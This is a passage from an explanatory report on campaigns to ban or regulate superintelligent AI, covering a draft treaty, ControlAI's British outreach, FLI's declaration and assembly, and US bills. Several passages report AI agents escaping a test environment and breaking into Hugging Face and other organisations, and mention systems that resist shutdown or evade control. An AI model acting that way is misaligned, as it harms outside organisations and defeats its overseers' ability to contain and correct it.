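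Critics who worry about enforcement usually have China in mind. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an American ban would have to come with international agreements and measures to deter anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. Hunt answered that the major powers have a selfish reason to agree, because they could lose control of their own military systems. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who signed the statement, cited a precedent, writing that Xi Jinping had asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. That promise required little sacrifice, though, since neither side had to give up a technology on which it was spending heavily.

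### The demand as a treaty

The most detailed answer to the charge of vagueness is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper cites the FLI statement and describes how a prohibition on superintelligence could work in practice. The institute is an American non-profit that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to kill everyone.

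The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. Since nobody can yet measure how close a model is to superintelligence, the coalition would limit the computation used to train models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

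Verification relies on tracking chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to do so in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

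Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. The coalition would therefore also prohibit some research on AI algorithms and research that could undermine verification. Existing models would stay in use during the halt, which might last for decades.

This proposal makes the demand much more concrete but also shows how restrictive it could be. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow, according to Scher and colleagues, and nobody considers it superintelligent. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The American bill for a ban, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets its threshold for a pause ten times higher than the treaty's limit, according to The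 Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Mowshowitz had argued that if superintelligence is still years away, as many critics believe, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime, but this treaty would require laboratories to stop training models above its limit at once.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and some risk of authoritarianism would remain, though they expect less of it than from the current race. They also admit that the political will does not exist. They think an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

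They add that a halt could appeal to people who do not fear rogue AI, because it would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems. That is probably true of a halt in the abstract, but the treaty would probably attract a much narrower group. A nationalist who signed the FLI statement would have to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, and a civil libertarian would have to accept restrictions on research. Neither had to consider these terms in October 2025.

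### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

In Britain, ControlAI used a different method from FLI's, approaching legislators one by one. The two groups have ties. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, is among ControlAI's backers, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, and Aguirre has endorsed its work. Starting in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, about three ControlAI advisers wrote to politicians to ask for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction and then asked for a signature.

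By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the signatures, 93 came from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nearly half of the politicians ControlAI met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but these produced only five to ten signatures.

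lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they took most of these figures from ControlAI itself. They declare this conflict of interest, and the names at least are public. Their comparison with older campaigns is less convincing. They note that Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, so ControlAI recruited faster. But speed of recruitment is a poor measure of influence. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a motion and, three and a half years after its launch, a climate law.

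ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* gives its signatories' names but not their parties. About 25 of the MPs on the list in May 2026 had won their seats for Labour in 2024, and only three for the Conservatives. All four Green MPs elected in 2024 signed, as did all four from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, five from the Scottish National Party and one Liberal Democrat. The peers who signed included many more Conservatives, among them Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Two Church of England bishops also signed.

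The list brings together people who agree on very little else, such as John McDonnell, a veteran of Labour's left, and Sir Desmond Swayne, who is on the right of the Conservative Party. But it includes nobody who won a seat for Reform UK, Nigel Farage's populist-right party, and the campaign found no British equivalent of Steve Bannon.

The British signatories also called for less than the Americans did. Their three-paragraph statement cites the warnings of extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and asserts that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". It calls on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not mention a prohibition.

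Labour had made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. A Labour politician who had also signed the FLI statement went further, arguing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the promised law should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

Other supporters had different priorities. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told Fortune (2026) that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". That is compatible with binding regulation, but a campaigner who wants a general slowdown would probably not put it first. On the whole, British supporters talked about security far more than about jobs, children or the arrogance of technology companies. When the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on superintelligence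 in January 2026, he cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI then asked its supporters for legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. His 11 co-sponsors, who included McDonnell and Swayne, came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

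On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that companies or individuals who broke the law could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

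The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Because this definition does not compare AI with human abilities, it avoids arguments over how many tasks a system has to master, but regulators would still have to recognise the danger before anyone built the system. The bill therefore lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", and how much ordinary AI development it would affect depends on what counts as a precursor.

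Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted Burnham to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

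This letter is a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list of 125 signatories, who had asked only for regulation. Some of them may not have had time to sign the letter. Even so, a ban had far fewer declared supporters than the roughly 325 MPs needed for a majority, and private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help. The Commons had provisionally scheduled the next debate for 13 November.

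### The government's response

Ministers have taken the risk more seriously over time but have not backed a ban on superintelligence. In November 2025 the government told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Burnham gave his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings in July 2026. When Sobel introduced his bill, the government declined to support it but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

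Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a "tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" that he wants other governments to accept: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

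Some of this resembles what ControlAI's supporters had requested, especially the plan to put AI first on the G20 agenda, but it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations. Burnham cited his conversations with the heads of AI laboratories and the government's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him on the growing risks. ControlAI had explained such events to a growing number of MPs and peers before they happened, which may have made them quicker to respond.

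None of the four guardrails bans superintelligence, and Burnham did not announce the binding law Labour had promised in 2024. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. The United States is a G20 member, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

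## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Sanders-Bannon assembly

While ControlAI recruited British politicians one at a time, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought people from opposing camps together in the United States and asked them to agree on a set of principles. It published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on 4 March 2026. In September it organised a public assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other.

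### A closed meeting in New Orleans

The coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and finalised it after a ratification meeting in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026) in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Max Tegmark of FLI issued the invitations, and that he had also invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, talked to Tegmark for months and helped draft the declaration, but could not attend the New Orleans meeting.

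Nguyen dates the New Orleans meeting to early January, but the conference page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and FLI's PDF of the text both give 26 to 28 January. The organiser's dates are more likely to be right.

About 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel, and none knew who else FLI had invited until they walked in. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Nguyen described the guest list as private, but the conference page lists about 100 people, including 12 FLI staff and six from Worldview Studio, the company that seems to have run the event.

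The other guests came from organisations that rarely meet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Progressive Democrats of America, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the union federation, and the journal *American Affairs* each sent someone. The conservative Heritage Foundation sent two people. The page lists Allen under *War Room*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, sent two senior people. The parents included Megan Garcia, who had campaigned against the state-law moratorium, and Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died in 2019 after a "choking challenge" on social media. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints sent the official who leads its work on AI governance.

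The guests came from a wide but uneven range of groups. Only a handful of the roughly 80 outside guests worked for plainly conservative organisations, while more than 20 came from groups that specialise in AI safety or AI policy. Nguyen reports that 94 per cent of those present approved even the least popular principle. In a group of 90, the remaining 6 per cent is about five people, so a principle could have reached that figure with nearly every conservative against it, though there is no sign that this happened. Allen said he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed on points such as not letting companies profit from children's emotional attachment to AI.

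FLI did not invite the AI companies. In 2017 it had held a conference at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers and executives drew up 23 principles for their field. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's futures programme, told Nguyen that leaving the industry out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events, she had seen corporate interests dominate through their size and money. The guest list includes Connor Leahy, who runs a small AI safety company called Conjecture, so the exclusion was apparently aimed at the big developers.

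Keeping out the people who build the largest models made it easier to agree on measures such as criminal penalties for executives, but it also meant that none of them were there to explain which rules a company could follow.

Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which later endorsed the declaration, described the discussions in a blog post, *Keep the Future Human*. She writes that Anthony Aguirre of FLI opened the meeting by accusing companies of a "race to replace" human workers and relationships. He asked for a declaration by the end of the conference. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Some compared the big platforms to feudal manor houses. Others worried about despair among young men, or about religious communities that felt unprepared for AI.

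Aguirre's "race to replace" became the theme of the preamble, which also accuses "an influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity. FLI wrote the preamble and was the only one to sign it, so a union could endorse the principles below it without accepting its account of the companies' aims. How much the guests contributed to the principles is less clear, since neither Hardin nor Nguyen reports which ones the meeting added or changed.

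### What the 33 principles ask for

FLI grouped the principles under five themes. Some themes suit one camp much better than the others.

| Theme | Number | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence for now; independent oversight | Loss of control |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies; no bailouts; shared prosperity | Labour, small business, distrust of big companies |
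| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting of children's attachment; chatbot testing; labels on AI content | Family and faith |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Free speech and religious practice; control over personal data | Civil liberties |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | Shared by most camps |

Agence France-Presse's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles. The difference may arise because the conference page lists the principle on honesty about what AI systems can do under both the first and last themes.

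The first theme contains the most drastic demands. One principle repeats the prohibition in FLI's 2025 statement with a small change. The 2025 prohibition was to last until scientists agreed that superintelligence "will be done safely", while the new one lasts until they agree that it "can be". The new wording is easier to satisfy, since it could be possible to build superintelligence safely even if the company building it is careless. Another principle rules out systems that replicate themselves, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or "autonomously self-improve". Companies might already be close to breaking the ban on self-improvement. At the New Orleans meeting, Aguirre said that Anthropic's Claude could write and improve its own code, though this is not necessarily the same as improving itself without people in charge.

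The declaration offers workers surprisingly little. Its preamble warns that AI could replace people in most jobs, but none of its principles mentions wages, unions or a right to be consulted at work. The "Shared Prosperity" principle calls for the benefits of AI to be shared broadly but doesn't specify how, so a free-market conservative could read it as a call for growth and lower prices, and Sanders could read it as a call for redistribution.

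The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled this gap with a supplementary statement, published on the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The institute asked for stronger collective bargaining, protection of workers' civil rights and of copyright, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. It also warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. This is a fairly ordinary union programme, and some of the conservative signatories would probably have refused to sign it.

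Parents' and religious groups did better. The third theme covers chatbot testing and limits on exploiting children's emotional attachment, and it would also stop companies from depriving children of experiences they need to grow up. One principle defends "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections" against AI substitutes. These provisions are more specific than most of the text on labour, perhaps because parents across the political spectrum already want similar things from chatbot companies.

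The principles on liberty are worded so that several camps can use them. Under them, AI "must not curtail" freedom of speech, religious practice or association. An ACLU lawyer might think of government surveillance, while a conservative broadcaster might think of social media companies that removed his posts. Neither has to decide what happens when these freedoms conflict with other parts of the declaration, such as the requirement that companies label AI-generated content.

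A few principles appeal to different camps for different reasons. "No Corporate Welfare" opposes bailouts for AI companies, which free-market conservatives see as interference and progressives see as gifts to the rich. The call for criminal penalties covers executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" and for catastrophic harm, so it appeals to both bereaved parents and people who fear human extinction.

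The ban on legal personhood for AI has perhaps the widest appeal. Religious signatories can see it as a defence of human uniqueness. Lawyers for injured families have reason to fear that a company would blame its AI if the law treated the AI as a separate person. AI safety researchers may worry that people could not switch off a system with rights. But under the same principle, developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood", which only makes sense if a machine could deserve it. A theologian who thinks no machine could deserve personhood can still sign, because the practical result is the same.

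### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration does not mention China or international agreements, although the superintelligence principle could hardly work without such an agreement. It also omits preemption, leaving open whether the states or Congress should write the rules. Nor does it cover data centres, taxes on AI companies, or racial or sexual discrimination by algorithms. Most of these subjects divide the parties, and discrimination was one of the main concerns of the civil-rights groups that fought the moratorium.

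The gap on weapons is harder to explain. Allen told Nguyen that participants had agreed that lethal autonomous weapons should not be left solely to AI. The published principles name only weapons of mass destruction, though a general demand for "meaningful human control" might cover autonomous weapons too. Nguyen notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over this question the week before publication. FLI may have wanted to avoid taking sides, but it gave no reason for the omission.

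### What endorsing it means

In FLI's PDF, one sentence comes between the preamble and the principles: "The signatories agree with the spirit of the following principles". This is a weak commitment, because someone can agree with the spirit of a rule and still object to its wording, its cost or any particular law that would carry it out. The website's version appears to leave the sentence out, so people who sign there may not realise that they can still object in these ways.

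The AFL-CIO Tech Institute qualified its support even further, writing that it "supports the spirit" of the principles and affirming the need for the five themes but not for each item under them. FLI first told Nguyen that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, then corrected this because the institute is a separate entity.

The loose terms helped the list grow. In its March announcement, FLI named 10 organisations and 11 people, and mentioned over 100 other individual endorsers. By November 2026 the website showed totals of 908 people and 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, was one of the four names displayed most prominently. FLI had excluded people like him from the New Orleans meeting, but he could evidently accept the spirit of what the participants wrote there.

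Weingarten thought the list would be useful as a threat. Her union could press lawmakers on children's safety by itself, she told Nguyen, but politicians would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined in. She called this a "key demanding coalition". Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, could not foresee any opposition to the declaration from the left or the right, but critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already called FLI's work "doomerism" that would help China, according to Agence France-Presse.

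An attempt at a closer alliance soon failed. In March, Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, another of the New Orleans guests, took part in a meeting of a new group, Humans First, in a New York church hall. Ornstein had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group had wanted to show that AI was too important for party politics. Exactly a month later, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy". Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, would lead it.

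This suggests that opponents who can sign the same text may still prefer to organise their own supporters separately. A conservative group can probably reach Trump's voters more easily than a mixed one, so the people involved had not necessarily fallen out.

### Why September

FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, at an unusually good moment for its cause, because campaigners who had warned for years about uncontrolled AI could now cite a real incident. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, had breached Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that a string of employees then resigned from leading AI companies over safety.

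The best known of those who resigned was Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reported that leaders at both companies called for slower development the following weekend, and that shares in AI companies fell around the world on Monday. Trump responded that day by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

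The campaigners also had reason to hurry because Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was due at the White House the following week and the midterm elections were in November. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had told CNN that a moratorium on AI would let China overtake the United States. According to Javaid and Huo, he supported guardrails but wanted companies rather than Congress to be responsible for safety.

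FLI had probably planned the assembly before much of this happened, since senators, film actors and an archbishop would be hard to book within a week of Coxon's resignation. The incidents better explain the attention the assembly received than the decision to hold it. They also gave the speakers a more urgent message than the declaration had offered in March, when FLI's announcement led with children, families and jobs.

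### The assembly and its speakers

Nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the all-day event. Several reports said Sanders and Bannon shared a stage, but Bannon walked on after Sanders had finished. Sanders's spokesperson said the two did not want to appear together and were not coordinating, according to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026). The article wrongly calls the two men the event's organisers, when FLI provided the platform, but the spokesperson's statement matches how the day went, with each man speaking separately and for himself.

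The table below combines the speakers that Scripps News listed with those whom Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named on the eve of the event.

| Camp | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Progressives, Democrats and unions | Bernie Sanders; Representative Greg Casar of Texas; Senator Richard Blumenthal; Alex Bores, a New York state legislator; Randi Weingarten |
| Republicans and the populist right | Steve Bannon; Senator Marsha Blackburn; Representative Chip Roy of Texas |
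| Religious leaders | Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals |
| Parents | Megan Garcia |
| Former AI company staff | Jacob Coxon |
| Actors | Ashley Judd; Joseph Gordon-Levitt |

Unlike Bannon, Blackburn and Roy had votes in Congress, so their presence matters more in that respect. Blackburn had also been central to defeating the state-law moratorium the year before. The list includes nobody from the Trump administration.

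Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", not a progressive or conservative issue. He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", a criticism that any Republican in the room would have found hard to repeat.

Other speakers were thinking about the election. Weingarten told Curi beforehand that she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that this would help "turn the tide" in November. Garcia wanted candidates from both parties to treat AI as a central issue. She also said parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety. Garcia's aims are compatible with a lasting alliance between the parties, but Republicans might reasonably question why they should help Weingarten elect Democrats.

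### Rival remedies

Sanders and Bannon sounded most alike when they talked about AI companies. Sanders objected that a "handful of oligarchs" were making decisions that belonged to the public. Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Both complained that the industry wanted profit without responsibility, and Bannon expected it to ask taxpayers for a bailout.

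Sanders and Bannon drew different conclusions from the companies' sudden interest in safety. Sanders argued that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of AI, society should not let them continue to improve it. According to Scripps News, Bannon accused the companies of covering up the danger and then using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". His concern also applies to the declaration, which opposes monopolies but calls for independent review before anyone develops certain advanced systems. A large company can afford such a review more easily than a new competitor can, so a badly designed rule could have the effect Bannon fears.

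The gap was much wider when they came to what the government should do.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act first? | Congress, through a bill with Greg Casar | Trump, through executive action |
| What should happen to advanced AI? | An immediate pause until there are safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Tougher restrictions, with more time before AI advances further |
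| What should the US do about China? | Negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital |
| Which precedent did he cite? | Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev | The containment of the Soviet Union |

Bannon argued that Congress would take too long. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is going to have to be executive action." He had a point about speed, since the Senate had not passed a comprehensive AI law in the 14 months after it rejected the moratorium. But the best argument for Sanders's approach is that a ban on superintelligence might have to outlast several presidents, any of whom could withdraw an executive order.

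Bannon's plan also fits poorly with a declaration he had endorsed. Under one of its principles, decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could reply that voters elected Trump, or that the principle was not meant to cover an order restraining companies. Still, a president acting alone because Congress is too slow is fairly close to what the principle rules out.

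Sanders's and Bannon's proposals on China conflict. Sanders wanted Trump to use the summit to negotiate with Xi. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He would stop sales of advanced chips, keep Chinese entities out of American capital markets and send Chinese researchers home. "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs", he said. These measures would give the Chinese government less reason to trust American promises or admit inspectors.

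The United States could pursue both remedies, though. During the Cold War it restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it over nuclear weapons. Chip controls could even give the United States something to trade for a treaty. But Bannon did not present his quarantine as leverage for negotiations. The Straits Times reported that he wanted to sever ties with China's AI sector rather than negotiate.

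Both plans depended on Trump. He would have to sign Bannon's order and negotiate Sanders's treaty, and Sanders's bill would need either his signature or a congressional override of his veto. The day before the assembly, Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax. According to Reuters, Bannon, who was still considered an ally, blamed the technology companies for Trump's reluctance to regulate. Sanders blamed Trump himself. Blaming the companies lets Bannon keep lobbying Trump, but that explanation would be harder to maintain if Trump kept refusing to regulate.

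Some conservatives had expected this kind of split. In December 2025, a free-market writer who had helped Glenn Beck with a book on the dangers of automation wrote in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he had almost the same fears as Sanders about job losses, privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. But he suspected that they would soon disagree about solutions, because he was reluctant to call for new regulations and worried that Sanders wanted heavy-handed ones. Bannon is less attached to free markets, so his objections to Sanders's bill would differ from this writer's.

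### What the platform commits them to

The assembly adopted no programme that bound either man. Bannon had endorsed the declaration in March, so he has publicly supported the spirit of a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, but this does not oblige him to back a particular bill. He told the audience that "we're not doomers". FLI's March announcement did not name Sanders among the endorsers, and speaking at the event did not require him to endorse the declaration. Sanders's permanent ban goes further than the declaration, whose prohibition would end if scientists and the public were satisfied.

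Bannon did take some political risk by appearing. He described himself and Sanders as the hardest partisans anyone could find and said they had to "rise above it". Praise like this from Bannon may make it easier for other Republicans to attend such events. It does less to help Sanders's bill, because a Republican could follow Bannon's example and still vote against the bill.

The quickest support came from the left. Stan reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill and chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Curi that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". Neither Javaid and Huo nor Scripps News reported any plan for Sanders and Bannon to write a bill or appear together again. The declaration remained their loosest and most lasting connection.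 In November its website still displayed Bannon's name at the top, alongside Susan Rice's, and the Progressive Democrats of America, who had once urged Sanders to run for president, had endorsed the same text.

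## Bills and state laws backed by both parties

Members of both parties had been writing AI bills together for a year by the time Sanders and Bannon spoke in Washington. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025, and other pairs followed. None of these bills on advanced AI had become law by early December 2026. The bill Sanders introduced after the assembly goes much further than any of them and has no known Republican sponsors.

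The table lists the main federal bills, marking Republicans (R), Democrats (D) and independents (I).

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory federal testing of the largest models | Pending; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors | Pending |
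| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Right to sue over harmful AI products | Pending |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Right to sue when AI agents hack someone | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working off-switch, which the government could order companies to use | Pending; Lieu plans to push it in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports and emergency powers | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it |
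| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Pending; Sanders plans to revive it in 2027 |

Hawley sponsors four of the seven bills, with three different Democrats, so the number of bipartisan bills can overstate how many Republicans are involved. Some other Republicans have joined in, though. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, announced his own kill-switch bill in September.

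Two of Hawley's bills deal with harms that people already experience. The GUARD Act would stop companies from offering minors chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, and would require them to check users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, which he wrote with Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, would treat an AI system as a product. People it injured could sue the developer over a defective design, as a driver can sue the maker of a faulty car. Enforcement through lawsuits works for both sponsors, because a conservative who dislikes federal agencies can support it without creating a new one.

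### How the Risk Evaluation Act would work

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the most ambitious of Hawley's bills. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every developer of such a system would have to take part. Developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) on request.

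The department's testers would then try to get around the model's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. They would estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident" and give the developer a formal report on the risks. Much of this testing would be classified.

Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these obligations, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing score, so a company that cooperated with the testers could still release a model that did badly. The government could keep a model off the market only while its developer refused to take part or to hand over what the department had asked for.

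Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice, and that this programme was certain to grow into active regulation. The first point is right, but that growth is less certain, because the department would need another act of Congress to refuse a licence, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new funding, although testing models of this size takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power.

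The sponsors clearly intend federal oversight to grow, however. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, among them "potential nationalization".

The ban on release does not stop a company from using an untested model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. This gap became more obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The bill would probably still have helped, because a developer's duty to take part begins when it prepares a training run, and government testers might have examined the system earlier.

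Hawley, a conservative, and Blumenthal, a liberal, could both sponsor the bill partly because of how it defines an adverse incident. The definition includes loss of control, weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries or terrorists, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Blumenthal could defend the bill as consumer and worker protection, and Hawley could defend it as national security and a check on Silicon Valley, without agreeing on which of these mattered most.

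The bill also postpones a decision on licensing, the question most likely to divide them. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later decisions. Supporters of licensing can treat the programme as a first step towards it, and sceptics can hope the results will show it to be unnecessary.

Some of the wording would cause trouble if Congress later attached penalties to it. The definition of "loss-of-control scenario," for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200.

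Few others cosponsored the bill. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, and 14 Republicans on the Commerce Committee who had not joined. The Tennessee cosponsor is evidently Sen. Blackburn. A long draft bill from her office contains the evaluation programme, the GUARD Act and rules on children's online safety, so she could see testing for loss of control as part of the same package as protecting children.

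Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders that month to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

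Congressional leaders did not act, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Senators told Stanciuc (2026) that none of the Senate's main AI bills would advance either (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reached much the same conclusion a day later.

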